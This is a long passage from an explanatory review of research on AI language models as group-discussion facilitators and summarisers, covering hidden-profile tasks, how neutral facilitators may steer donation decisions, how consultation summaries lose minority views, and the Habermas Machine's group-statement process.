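The second task also had a clear rule for finding the answer, which was to count exceptional ratings. Participants had to pass a test on this rule before starting. The facilitator's summaries then listed how many exceptional ratings the group had mentioned for each candidate, so once the ratings were in the chat, a summary could almost give the answer. GPT-4o also kept a list of pros and cons, but its groups still had to decide how much each one mattered. Most real committees have to do this too, so the gain in the hiring task may be larger than they should expect.

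Several other differences could have contributed:

- Alsobay and colleagues' groups had five members instead of three, which gave each person less time to speak.
- They received a flat payment of $3.75, while members of the hiring groups could each earn a $1.50 bonus on top of $2.80 if all three chose the best candidate. This gave them a reason to be right and also a reason to agree.
- The hiring groups had a newer model, GPT-5, which chose when to speak.
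- GPT-4o never argued against a group's favourite, whereas 56% of members with a private facilitator and 76% of those with a shared one saw a devil's-advocate message.

Research with human groups gives some reason to think that the devil's-advocate messages helped. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, teams that used a devil's advocate made better decisions than teams that discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the best option is harder to find, as in the task with the cities. Conflict may be less of a problem when a model raises the objection, because it has no standing in the team to lose. Some researchers have built devil's-advocate systems to protect people in the minority.

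No experiment has changed these features one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain. The model itself is probably not the main reason, since GPT-4o could already draw out more facts. Its groups failed at the next step, where different starting positions, a clear rule and a challenge to the favourite would all be useful. *Process gains in group decision making* (Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt, 2011) similarly concludes that tools for such tasks must address both poor discussion and the limits of individual judgment. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that future facilitators could pause regularly so that members can reconsider what they have heard, or have them rank the options step by step before deciding.

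### When to speak, and to whom

GPT-4o posted on a fixed schedule, and participants rated it as more distracting than the human facilitators, though neither distracted them much. Some complained that it repeated itself, interrupted the conversation or made them feel rushed. Its messages averaged 79 words, and long messages push other people's comments up the screen. Posting only when there is a reason to should reduce interruptions, but neither experiment compared this directly with a fixed schedule.

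GUIDE, the facilitator from Liu and colleagues, also decides after each participant's message whether to speak. It took 24.7% fewer turns than the facilitators it replaced, which could choose when to speak too. Its groups reported slightly less friction, so a facilitator can probably say less without making the discussion less pleasant. But the groups' tasks had no hidden right answer, and a facilitator that stays silent too often might miss the one member who knows something important.

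A facilitator also has to choose between speaking to one person and speaking to everyone. GPT-4o often singled people out in front of the group, with messages like "Red, we haven't heard from you". Some participants said this reminded them to contribute, but others felt pressured. A private message avoids the embarrassment of being singled out publicly. In *How Should the Agent Communicate to the Group?*, Do, Kong and colleagues compared messaging members who contributed little publicly, messaging them privately, and asking another member to invite them to speak. According to Córdova and colleagues, the private messages worked better, but participants found them less transparent.

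In the hiring experiment, private and public facilitation led to the same number of correct decisions, but people preferred public facilitation. They gave it higher average ratings on all eight questions about the facilitator, and seven of these differences were statistically significant. The largest difference was in how much people felt they were collaborating with the facilitator. Some members with private facilitators disliked that everyone was getting different messages. Their complaint is reasonable, because nobody in the group can check what a private facilitator tells the others. One compromise would be to privately invite quiet members to contribute, but post summaries and objections publicly.

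### Comparison with human facilitators

GPT-4o got groups to share about 2.5 more facts than the human facilitators did. The most visible difference was how often they addressed a particular member, which GPT-4o did in 68% of its messages in an average discussion and the human facilitators did in 25% of theirs. Nearly a quarter of the human facilitators never did it. The humans wrote slightly more messages, but these averaged only nine words. Participants rated GPT-4o higher for encouraging people to share information and for summarising it, and lower only for being distracting. The groups' decisions were similar, with 30% of human-facilitated groups and 23% of AI-facilitated groups choosing Eldoron.

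These human facilitators were ordinary participants given a few lines of instructions, and their groups shared barely more facts than groups with no help, so they were easy to outperform. Neither experiment included trained human facilitators, and Córdova and colleagues had no human facilitators at all. A professional would probably call on quiet members as readily as GPT-4o did, and might also notice when someone is holding back. But professionals are expensive. The 316 meeting facilitators in the United States that Alsobay and colleagues looked up typically charge $1,500 to $3,000 a day.

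People may also respond differently to the same message if they think a machine wrote it. In *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation*, participants read heated online conversations that each ended with a message from a facilitator. They rated the facilitator as less warm and less competent when it was labeled as an AI, even though the messages were identical. People who had already seen an AI facilitator at work were much less averse to one. Alsobay and colleagues' participants similarly tended to prefer whichever kind of facilitation they had just experienced, including none.

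## How a neutral facilitator shifts what a group decides

The facilitators in these experiments did not know which city or candidate was best, but they still chose what to summarise and whom to question. A neutral facilitator, one that favours none of the options, has to make such choices, and they can affect the result. Steering happens when the AI's presence or manner shifts what a group discusses or decides, whether or not anyone intended it. It is easy to miss when a question has no right answer, because nobody can tell from the decision alone that the group was steered.

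### Choices a facilitator can't avoid

Wang and Dow (2026), in *Designing AI-Supported Focus Groups*, draw on earlier research to list ways an AI facilitator could influence a discussion. Its summaries may become the official version of what the group thinks, its nudges may put individuals on the spot, and its tracking of topics may pressure the group to finish early. They ran no experiment, and the evidence for these effects is uneven.

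The order in which a facilitator puts options to a vote can by itself decide which one wins. Suppose the three members of a small co-operative can afford only one project. Ana ranks them roof, heating, windows. Ben ranks them heating, windows, roof, and Cleo ranks them windows, roof, heating. In votes between two projects, the roof beats the heating 2–1, the heating beats the windows 2–1, and the windows beat the roof 2–1. If the facilitator starts with the roof against the heating, the roof wins and then loses to the windows. If it starts with the heating against the windows, the heating wins and then loses to the roof. The project left out of the first vote always wins.

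Charles Plott and Michael Levine studied agenda control after their flying club had to choose its aircraft by majority vote and they had a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that controlling the agenda can sometimes be enough to control the decision, though they did not know how widely this holds.

Few studies have examined agenda control by language models. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (2026), one copy of a model chose the final proposal, and then all three copies voted on it. But each copy was told to get the best result for its own constituency, so the agenda setter was not neutral, and no people took part. No experiment appears to have tested whether a model can change a human group's decision by reordering the topics it discusses.

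The closest experiments concern which arguments come up. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (2025) describes two randomised trials in which a chatbot joined ten-minute discussions about using AI in healthcare and raised points nobody had considered. This widened the range of arguments, even when the bot's name identified it as an AI. However, the bot supplied arguments itself, which a neutral facilitator would not do.

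The evidence about calling on particular members is better, but it mostly concerns what people say, not what they decide. Alsobay and colleagues' GPT-4o facilitator often addressed members by name, and its groups shared more facts but didn't make better choices. In the hiring experiment, Córdova and colleagues' shared facilitator nudged about three in five participants, yet members' word counts stayed about as unequal as in groups without a facilitator. The facilitator also sent other kinds of message, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the nudges. Calling on people can also introduce bias. Some participants in Liu and colleagues' first study complained that the facilitator followed up with only one or two members.

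The wording of a question matters partly because of anchoring, people's tendency to shift their judgment towards a number they have just seen. Some of the rules GUIDE learned from Liu and colleagues' transcripts favour a focused question over a template with numbers already filled in. The judging model chose messages based on GUIDE's rules about message form 61% to 65% of the time. Nobody tested whether those rules changed what groups decided.

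A facilitator can also end a discussion too early by announcing that the group agrees. No experiment appears to have varied this alone. Some designs let the group decide when to move on. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform that more than 30,000 people have used for video discussions. Any participant can call a private poll on whether to leave the current topic. The poll passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with a minimum of two. Otherwise, the software usually moves the group on once the topic has taken 120% of its allotted time.

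The Stanford platform also posts no summaries and shows everyone the queue of speakers. Early testers preferred this open queue to a slightly fairer one whose workings they couldn't see. But the organisers still choose the order of topics, so they have some of the influence a facilitator would otherwise have.

### Dividing money between charities

The most direct evidence of steering comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, in which Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had groups of three divide $7,200 of real donations among nine charities. In each of three rounds, members privately divided a budget among three charities, discussed it by text for five minutes, and then privately divided it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the donations, so members had a reason to compromise.

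The first study compared GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as facilitators. It included 204 people in 68 groups, and every group had a round with each model. All three had the same one-sentence prompt, which told them to help the group explore how to split the donation and move towards consensus on exact percentages.

The second study compared two styles of facilitation against having no facilitator. It included 675 people in 225 groups, and each group tried all three conditions in random order. Gemini 2.5 Flash played both facilitators. The summarising facilitator had instructions to recap members' views, point out shared themes and tensions, and suggest next steps. The principles-based facilitator had instructions to stay silent unless it noticed one of six problems, such as one person dominating or the group agreeing without giving reasons. Both prompts described the facilitator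 as neutral and instructed it not to introduce its own ideas.

Parisi and colleagues scored agreement from 0 to 100 before and after each discussion. The table shows averages from the second study.

| Measure | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in agreement | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Share given to Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
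| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality of turns (variance) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| Words from the facilitator | 0 | 186 | 120 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (out of 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Neither facilitator in Parisi and colleagues' study significantly increased agreement, whereas Córdova and colleagues' facilitators made unanimous votes much more likely. One likely reason for the difference is that Parisi and colleagues' groups had little room to improve, since at least half of their discussions without a facilitator ended with a perfect score.

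Agreement hardly changed, but groups divided the money differently when they had a facilitator. They gave Global Fund for Women, which supports women's rights organisations, 5.5 percentage points less of the round's budget with the principles-based facilitator and 3.8 points less with the summarising one. The larger drop is a sixth of the 33% each charity would get in an even split. If every group had equal weight in the payout, the two shifts together cost the charity roughly $65, compared with the $712 it received from the second study. The sum is small, but someone who looked only at the agreement scores would have missed the effect.

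### How a repeated number could become an anchor

Parisi and colleagues propose that facilitators steered groups by restating members' proposals. Suppose two members want to give a charity about 30% and a third suggests 5%. If the facilitator's recap lists the 5% beside the other figures, the group may treat it as a serious option to accommodate. The others may then settle on 20% instead of ignoring the outlier. This could explain why the shifts tended to be larger for charities on which unfacilitated groups varied most, since discussions of those charities would produce more extreme proposals.

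One transcript from the first study shows how this might happen. The group was dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. A member called Bear had chosen 40/40/20. Another, Alligator, had chosen 50/50/0 but offered to change. Gemini repeated both splits and asked whether the group was "firm on focusing solely on animal welfare". Bear then offered to accept 50/50/0. Gemini proposed it, asked the others one by one whether they agreed, and announced a final decision less than three minutes after the discussion began. But Alligator had already stated the 50/50/0 split, so Bear might have switched without Gemini.

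In other transcripts, the facilitator seems to influence the group through its wording or by proposing options itself. Claude Haiku asked a member who had wanted to give 70% to one charity whether they were moving to "this more balanced split" of 40/30/30. The phrase sounds neutral but makes the original proposal seem unreasonable. GPT-5 mini went further by proposing three splits before anyone in its group had stated a preference, and one member picked one of them.

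A facilitator that keeps the group's records can also shift a decision through a simple error. In the same discussion, a member called Swan asked for a 40-40-20 split with 20% for a rainforest charity, but GPT-5 mini recorded the rainforest share as 40%. Its proposed compromise therefore gave the rainforest 21% and aid to Sudan 45%, when the correct averages were 14% and 52%. The chat closed four seconds later, before anyone could object.

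Parisi and colleagues inferred the anchoring explanation from transcripts. They did not test it by having facilitators repeat proposals in some groups and not in others. If restatement were the main cause, the drop for Global Fund for Women should have been larger with the facilitator that specialised in recaps than with the principles-based one, which mainly asked questions. It was smaller, though the difference may be due to chance. Restatement also doesn't explain why this charity lost money, since an outlying proposal can be high as well as low.

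### Feeling included

Participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator. The most common reason across the two facilitators combined was that they made the discussion more inclusive, mentioned by 90 people who preferred the summarising facilitator and 106 who preferred the principles-based one. However, more people praised the summarising facilitator for adding structure (141) and the principles-based one for asking useful questions (134). People who preferred no facilitator mostly said their group already agreed, and some found the AI disruptive.

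The measurements show no matching gain. Members took turns about as unequally with a facilitator as without one, and their ratings of feeling heard were 4.4 with either facilitator and 4.5 without. Their messages fell from 15.0 to 14.0 per discussion, a drop small enough to be chance. The summarising facilitator wrote more words than all three members together. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". The paper's abstract also says that participants trusted the process more, but none of the survey questions listed in the paper is about trust.

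The principles-based facilitator identified uneven participation 277 times and chose to invite quieter members to speak in 251 of those cases, though it did not always post a message. It may have had little imbalance to correct. Members took about five turns each in a discussion without a facilitator, and typically differed from their group's average by only about 1.5 turns (a variance of 2.22). A committee in which one person does most of the talking would be a better test.

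Counting turns can also miss inclusion. A facilitator might get a member to explain an objection they would otherwise have kept to themselves, without changing how many messages they send. GPT-4o similarly drew out more facts in Alsobay and colleagues' experiment. But the ratings of feeling heard didn't rise, as they should have if the charity facilitators had made members feel more included. People may have been describing what the facilitator seemed to be trying to do.

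Preferences were an even worse guide in the first study. People preferred GPT-5 mini and Gemini to Claude Haiku, but agreement rose most on average in Haiku's groups (27.9 points, compared with 26.2 for Gemini and 17.3 for GPT-5 mini), and people in those groups reported feeling slightly more heard. Haiku also wrote less than half as much as either of the others, which left people more room to talk.

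### How strong is the evidence of steering?

Parisi and colleagues designed the second study to detect changes in agreement and describe the analysis of individual charities as exploratory. Nine charities and two facilitators gave 18 comparisons, any of which could show a difference by chance. The reported p-values for Global Fund for Women are below 0.001. If they are right, the results remain significant after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

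The p-values may be too low. The researchers used Welch's t-test, which assumes that observations are independent, but the answers of three people who have just negotiated a split are not. The paper doesn't mention an adjustment for this, or whether the researchers averaged each group's answers before the test. If they treated members as separate observations and the members of each group fully agreed, the test would have counted every group three times. Correcting this would divide the test statistic by √3 and raise a p-value of 0.001 to about 0.06. If members agreed only partly, the correction would be smaller.

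Both facilitators shifted money in the same direction, but this is also weaker evidence of a real effect than it seems, because the researchers compared both with the same unfacilitated discussions. Only about 75 of those unfacilitated groups discussed this charity. If they happened to be unusually generous to it, both facilitators would appear to have reduced donations. The reported shifts compare only final allocations, so they don't rule out differences between the groups before they talked. The researchers recorded everyone's initial allocation, so they could check this.

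The evidence from the first study is weaker still, because that study had no groups without a facilitator. Groups facilitated by Gemini gave more to IFAW, an animal welfare charity, than the unfacilitated groups in the second study did, but the people in the two studies may have had different preferences.

Given these problems, it is plausible but not established that the facilitators moved money away from Global Fund for Women, and the size of any shift is very uncertain. A result for one charity is also weak evidence of which options a facilitator would favour in another discussion.

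The setting also limits the findings. In a five-minute conversation, one recap may be the last thing members read before they decide. In a longer discussion, members would have time to challenge the recap, but the facilitator would also have more chances to repeat it. The charity task involved little conflict, and nobody had private information to share. Members with more at stake might resist the facilitator's influence, or they might rely on the facilitator more. Participants who said the outcome mattered to them were less likely to prefer a discussion without a facilitator.

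The experiment had no human facilitator for comparison, so it can't show whether AI steers groups more than a person would. A trial in Finland offers a partial comparison. According to Gelauff and colleagues, it randomly assigned people to deliberate in person with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. Opinions shifted by similar amounts in all three groups. This suggests that a restrained automated process can produce results much like a trained moderator's, but the platform avoids the recaps that Parisi and colleagues suspect caused the shifts in their experiment.

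### Is a shift harmful if there is no right answer?

People deliberate partly to change their minds, so a change in the result isn't necessarily a harm. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) treats a change of opinion as neither good nor bad in itself. In the study, an AI helped some people reflect before a group discussion. The researchers compared which way opinions moved in three conditions and found no difference, which they took as a sign that the AI had not systematically steered people. This check is useful, but it can miss an AI that pushes some groups one way and others the opposite way.

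A discussion without a facilitator isn't a perfect standard either. The first person to name a figure can anchor the group, just as a recap can, and a confident member may end the discussion before anyone objects. A facilitator that counteracts these influences will change some decisions, probably for the better.

The reason for the shift therefore matters more than its size. Suppose a facilitator asks what each charity would do with the money, and members realise that one has only vague plans. If they later learned that this question had led them to give that charity less, they would probably stand by their decision. They would be less likely to stand by it if they learned that they had given less because the facilitator happened to repeat the lowest figure. Parisi and colleagues did not ask members whether they would still endorse their decision after learning how the facilitator might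 have affected it, so the results can't show which kind of shift occurred.

A facilitator's bias also matters more when the same model chairs many groups. Imagine 100 neighbourhood groups, each with its own human chair whose habits move the group's budget for parks by 5 percentage points, up or down at random. These shifts would mostly cancel out, leaving an average change of about half a point. If the same model chaired every group and moved each budget 5 points in the same direction, the average would change by 5 points. Human chairs share some biases, so their effects wouldn't cancel out this neatly, but a small bias in one widely used model could still lead to a policy that nobody chose.

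Liu and colleagues warn that people could also deliberately misuse facilitators to steer groups. They note that GUIDE's rules are readable and that it records which rules it applied to each decision. Participants in their studies moved towards the political proposals they discussed by an average of 0.15 points on a five-point scale. The shift appeared in both studies, but every group had an AI facilitator, so the discussion itself may have caused it.

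A record of this kind would be more useful to an auditor than to the people in the chat. Group members are unlikely to question a recap from a facilitator they believe is neutral, even though they might argue with the same numbers if another member proposed them.

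## What summaries do to minority opinions

Members of a discussion can object when a facilitator's recap leaves something out. People who respond to a public consultation rarely get that chance, because officials may read only a summary of what thousands of people wrote. Governments now use language models for part of this work. According to *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), at least seven US federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse public comments. Canada's industry department, ISED (2026), used four models to find common themes in more than 64,600 answers to a consultation on AI.

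BetaKit, a technology news site, criticized the Canadian summary in *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* for not saying how many people held each view. Geist (2026), in *An Illusion of Consensus*, compared the government's account of 32 expert reports with the reports themselves. The experts disagreed about how far to regulate AI, but the summary presented trust as a goal that everyone shared. Geist used AI summaries of the reports for this comparison, and government staff also reviewed the official analysis, so it's unclear how much the models contributed to playing down the disagreement.

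### How a rare view drops out

The simplest method is to paste every comment into one prompt and ask for a summary. Larger systems divide the work. The UK Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) describes a tool that has analysed 200,000 responses in these steps:

1. Software shuffles the responses and splits them into batches.
2. A model lists the themes in each batch. The tool repeats the first two steps several times with new shuffles.
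3. Another model merges similar themes into a single list.
4. Staff read a random sample of responses and correct the list.
5. Several models compare each response with the list, and the tool assigns a theme if most of them agree.
6. Staff write the report, using the themes and estimates of how common each one is.

Suppose 300 residents comment on a proposed cycle lane, and three of them point out that its raised kerb would stop wheelchair users from getting from a parked car to the pavement. If the software splits the comments at random into six batches of 50, there is a 56% chance that the three land in different batches. Each of those batches then contains the point only once among 50 comments, so the model may leave it off the list. Repeated shuffling helps because two of the three comments will sometimes land in the same batch.

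Even if the list includes the point, the merging step may combine it with others under a broader theme such as "parking and access". The council then reads that some residents worried about access, but not that the kerb is the problem. A model looking for arguments for and against the lane may also skip a comment that takes no clear position, such as "I may be wrong, but could the kerb be awkward for my brother's chair?" With 300 comments, a 400-word page has little more than one word for each, so some points must be left out.

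Staff can't reliably tell whether a summary has left out a rare view by reading a sample of responses. If 1% of respondents hold a view, a random sample of 100 responses has a 63% chance of including it, and staff would have to read about 300 to raise this to 95%. The Department for Transport chooses its sample sizes to catch main themes. Its tool separately lists "golden insights", which are points that few people raised but that could matter for policy.

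It is uncertain how many rare points the tool still misses. In a blind test, it found 75% of the 165 main themes that human analysts had identified, but the test did not cover golden insights. In live consultations, it found 90% of the golden insights on the final list, but staff produced that list by correcting the tool's suggestions, which makes agreement more likely.

### The DeliberationBank study

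*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (Zhu et al., 2025) provides the most direct evidence on minority opinions. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, contains 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions about topics such as tipping and refugee policy. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions.

Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion and rated one of the summaries on a five-point scale. They rated how well it represented their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would approve of policymakers using it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict how someone with a given opinion would rate a given summary, so they could test 18 models without recruiting new raters for every summary. On a scale from 0 to 1, average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model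 to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini.

For the test on minorities, Zhu and colleagues collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether US tariffs would have a positive or negative impact, and how AI had changed people's lives. The table shows how much lower the judge's representativeness scores were for minority opinions than for the rest, under two definitions of a minority.

| Minority | Tariffs | AI and daily life |
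|---|---|---|
| People who thought most Americans disagreed with them | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| Statistical outliers | 0.03 on average | 0.04 on average |

The researchers also randomly split the opinions into two groups with the same relative sizes as the outliers and the rest. The gap between these groups was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the difference in group size doesn't explain the results. When they repeated the outlier test on all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036. It ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across models, so choosing a different model would hardly help.

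These gaps are small. One step on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the largest gap, 0.08, is about two-thirds of a step. But the gaps are averages, so some opinions could have lost much more. A gap of 0.05 could mean that every minority opinion lost a little, or that one in ten dropped from the highest rating to the lowest while the others lost nothing.

### Two different minorities

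Under the self-reported definition, participants counted as the minority if they said their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Those who said it didn't, or that they weren't sure, counted as the rest.

To find statistical outliers, the researchers used software that turns each opinion into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They grouped the tariff opinions by stance and the AI opinions by topic. Within each group, they picked the 10% of opinions most isolated from their neighbours.

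The two definitions picked out mostly different people. Of those who met at least one definition, only 9.0% met both on tariffs and 9.6% on AI. The tariff figures imply that about 110 people considered themselves in the minority, 108 were outliers, and 18 met both definitions. If the two labels were unrelated, about 12 people would meet both by chance.

This makes sense because the definitions measure different things. Participants had not seen one another's answers, so their self-reports show how alone they felt. One participant who reported being in the minority was unsure whether tariffs would help and wanted more data, but many others said the same. Outliers wrote something unusual but may not have known it. One thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race, and another used AI to help brew kombucha.

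Zhu and colleagues suggest that summaries neglect the two groups for different reasons. People who feel alone tend to write with less confidence, while outliers raise points that a model focused on common patterns will miss. If so, the two problems need different remedies. Telling a model to look for unusual arguments might get the comment about race into the summary without helping the person who wanted more data.

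Neither definition matches the most familiar meaning of a minority, the smaller side in a disagreement. The researchers looked for outliers within each stance, so whether someone counted as a minority depended on how unusual their argument was among people who took the same side, regardless of that side's size. Nor does either definition refer to ethnic or religious minorities. Anyone who says that a summarising tool is "fair to minorities" should therefore specify which people they mean and how they identified them.

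### How far to trust the judge

DeliberationJudge's scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, compared with about 0.20 for the best general-purpose model, but they still left most of the variation in the ratings unexplained. On two questions that were not in its training data, the correlations fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. The tariff and AI questions were in its training data, so the minority results don't depend on this weaker performance.

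Random errors by the judge probably didn't create the gaps, since they would mostly cancel out over 1,000 opinions, but a systematic error could have. Outliers are unlike most of the opinions the judge was trained on. If the judge gives low scores to unfamiliar opinions, its scores will show a gap even when the summaries cover those opinions well. The random split can't detect this problem, because randomly chosen opinions are mostly typical ones. Having people in the minority rate the summaries would be a better check.

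The study also didn't include summaries written by people, so it can't show whether models neglect minorities more than officials do. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) found that, across 12 Swiss popular votes, model-written statements of at most 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) generally covered more of the views within a party than the party's own press release did. This is a loose comparison, because models played the party's lawmakers and parties don't write press releases to show their internal disagreements.

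### Does the order of comments matter?

Models can overlook material in the middle of a long text, so a comment's place in the list might affect whether it reaches the summary. The DeliberationBank paper is inconsistent about this. Its introduction lists order bias among the problems it identified, but its results section reports no meaningful effect of order. An appendix reports tests of two models on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, which found no consistent pattern. Enríquez and colleagues cite the study as evidence that summaries are sensitive to order, but the reported results don't support that.

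Other research on order effects is mixed. *When Bigger Isn't Better* (Huang, Maab and Yamagishi, 2026) found no significant effect when 13 models summarised sets of news articles. But *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) found clear effects in summaries of 50 European Parliament debates. Claude models favoured early speakers, while two small models, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, favoured late ones. GPT-5 showed little bias.

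The difference may be due to what each study measured. Cunningham and colleagues checked whether a summary credited each speaker with their own points. In a list of 1,000 anonymous comments, many people make the same common points, so a model can ignore the middle of the list and still report them, but it may miss a rare point that appears only once. The DeliberationBank researchers averaged over all comments at each position, which could hide an order effect that applied only to rare views. Shuffling the comments and summarising them several times is an easy precaution.

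### Keeping more views in the summary

Combining people's opinions before a model writes the summary can reduce the loss. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) tested this on film reviews. A model first recorded what each critic thought of seven aspects of a film, such as its plot and pacing. A formula then found the set of judgments that differed least from the critics' own. Finally, a model turned these judgments into sentences and combined them into a paragraph.

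This greatly helped weak models. When Llama 3.2 3B was given all the reviews and asked to fuse them, it scored 1.45 out of 10 for covering the critics' opinions and 1.18 for showing disagreement. Those scores rose to 6.89 and 6.42, partly because some of the earlier summaries had been incomplete or unusable. Qwen3-14B already scored 7.17 for coverage and stayed at about the same level. GPT-5 scored 5.35 for showing disagreement when the researchers combined the two methods, and 6.66 with fusion alone. GPT-4.1 gave all these scores. The researchers also checked the summaries of 50 films themselves and saw similar patterns.

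Whether the method protects a minority depends on the formula. Suppose seven critics liked a film's pacing and three disliked it. A formula that minimises total disagreement gives "good", because that contradicts three critics and "bad" contradicts seven, so the summary omits the three dissenters' view. Under a formula that minimises the largest disagreement with any one critic, "good" and "bad" tie, and averaging them gives "mixed". But that formula would also give "mixed" if 99 critics liked the pacing and one didn't. The fixed list of aspects is another limit, because the first step drops complaints about anything not on it.

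Cunningham and colleagues tried a more open structure on the parliamentary debates. In their two-level method, a model first summarised each speech under headings such as issue, position, argument and proposal. It then summarised the material under each heading across all the speeches and combined these summaries into a final one.

The researchers scored each summary by having another model try to reconstruct each speaker's contribution from it, then comparing the result with the original speech. This method catches errors that ordinary similarity scores nearly miss. In an invented debate, John supports spending more on doughnuts and Paul calls it a waste. A summary that swapped their opinions scored 0.72 on an ordinary measure, close to the 0.79 for a correct summary. Speaker-by-speaker scoring gave the swapped summary 0.50 and the correct one 0.77.

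The table shows how accurately summaries represented speakers at different points in a debate. The scores are calculated from the coefficients of Cunningham and colleagues' statistical model, and higher scores are better.

| Model | Method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Single step | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Two-level | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
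| GPT-5 | Single step | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5 | Two-level | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | Single step | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Phi-4 | Two-level | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The two-level method made the scores more equal, though with Claude and GPT-5 it covered the first speakers somewhat less accurately. With Phi-4, a shorter version that went straight from the speech summaries to the final one widened the gap between the last speaker, whose score rose to 0.55, and the middle speaker, whose score stayed at 0.08. Simply telling the models to give every speaker equal attention did not reduce the order bias.

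The two-level method did not remove other biases. Speakers of less widely used languages still fared worse, and Claude's summaries still included more of what left-of-centre parties had said. The study didn't measure whether speakers held minority opinions. Its method should help a lone dissenter who speaks in the middle of a debate, but perhaps not one whose point the model treats as unimportant.

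### Space by share or by distinctness

To judge whether a summary gives a minority too little space, we have to decide how much the minority should get. Suppose 216 of the 300 residents support the cycle lane, 81 oppose it because of lost parking, and three raise the kerb problem. Dividing a 400-word page in proportion to the size of each group gives them 288, 108 and 4 words. Dividing it equally among the three views gives each about 133. Four words can't explain the problem with the kerb, but a third of the page would make it look like a major objection.

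Huang, Maab and Yamagishi measured both kinds of fairness in news summaries, and no family of models did well on every measure. In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) found that prompts drawing attention to how often each opinion occurs made summaries fairer, especially with larger models. But in the news study, prompts meant to reduce bias also made summaries mention fewer of the people and organisations in the articles.

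The main argument for giving each opinion space in proportion to its support is that readers take space as a sign of popularity. If a summary gives three people as much room as 216, the council may think the town is evenly divided. Giving space to arguments according to how distinct they are would also reward anyone who submits an unusual one, however weak.

The number of comments is often a poor guide to public opinion. The Department for Transport points out that people choose whether to respond to a consultation, so the share of responses that mention a theme doesn't measure the share of the public that agrees with it. Organised campaigns can also inflate the numbers. The US Federal Communications Commission received about 25 million comments on its internet rules in 2017, and many came from campaigns that supplied the text.

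One specific comment can also be more useful than many general ones. Spangher and colleagues used a model to compare comments with the parts of US regulations they concerned. Agencies had adopted the commenter's wording in 10.8% of cases where they changed an existing provision and 26% of cases where they added a new one. A summary that mentioned only popular themes would omit many of these suggestions.

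The right balance therefore depends on whether officials want to know how respondents divide on a question, where share matters, or what could go wrong with a plan, where distinctness matters. A summary can serve both purposes by reporting numbers separately from reasons. In the cycle-lane example, it could say that 72% of respondents support the lane, then describe the kerb problem in one full sentence, including that three residents raised it. The council would learn about the problem without mistaking it for a popular objection.

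Somebody still has to decide which rare points to include. The kombucha comment was highly distinctive but would be little use to a policymaker. The Department for Transport leaves this decision to its staff, who can reword or drop any golden insight. If 40 such points remained at 20 words each, they would fill two pages, so a council that wants to see them all may need a longer document.

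## Statements written on behalf of the whole group

A joint statement is harder to write than a summary, because members have to endorse it as their common position. They can accept a summary as accurate even if they disagree with most of the opinions in it. If three of five members favour a plan, a statement that simply supports it misrepresents the other two, while one that satisfies all five may have very little content.

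The Habermas Machine is the best-known system for writing statements on behalf of a whole group. Google DeepMind named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and leading theorist of deliberation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it on questions about British politics, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

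### How the Habermas Machine works

The group usually has five members, who never talk to one another. Each has five minutes to write a private opinion, which averages 65 words. One language model reads all the opinions and drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule uses the predicted rankings to pick a winner. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine as running four of these simulated elections, with 16 drafts in each. The members then rank the four winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.

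Next, each member writes a private criticism of the winning statement. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the members vote again. Finally, they say whether they prefer the original winner or the revised one. The process could continue, but the experiments stopped after one round of criticism, which took about 15 minutes in total.

The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares the drafts in pairs. A draft that beats every other draft head to head wins. If no draft does, as in the co-operative's circular votes on the roof, the heating and the windows, the rule compares the strength of the chains of victories. One reason to use it is that near-identical drafts don't split the vote.

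Suppose Maya and Luke want to lower the voting age and Joan doesn't. The first model writes three drafts:

- **All elections:** lower the voting age to 16 for every election.
- **Local first:** lower it for local elections now and national ones later.
- **Trial:** try it in a few areas and keep the age at 18 elsewhere.

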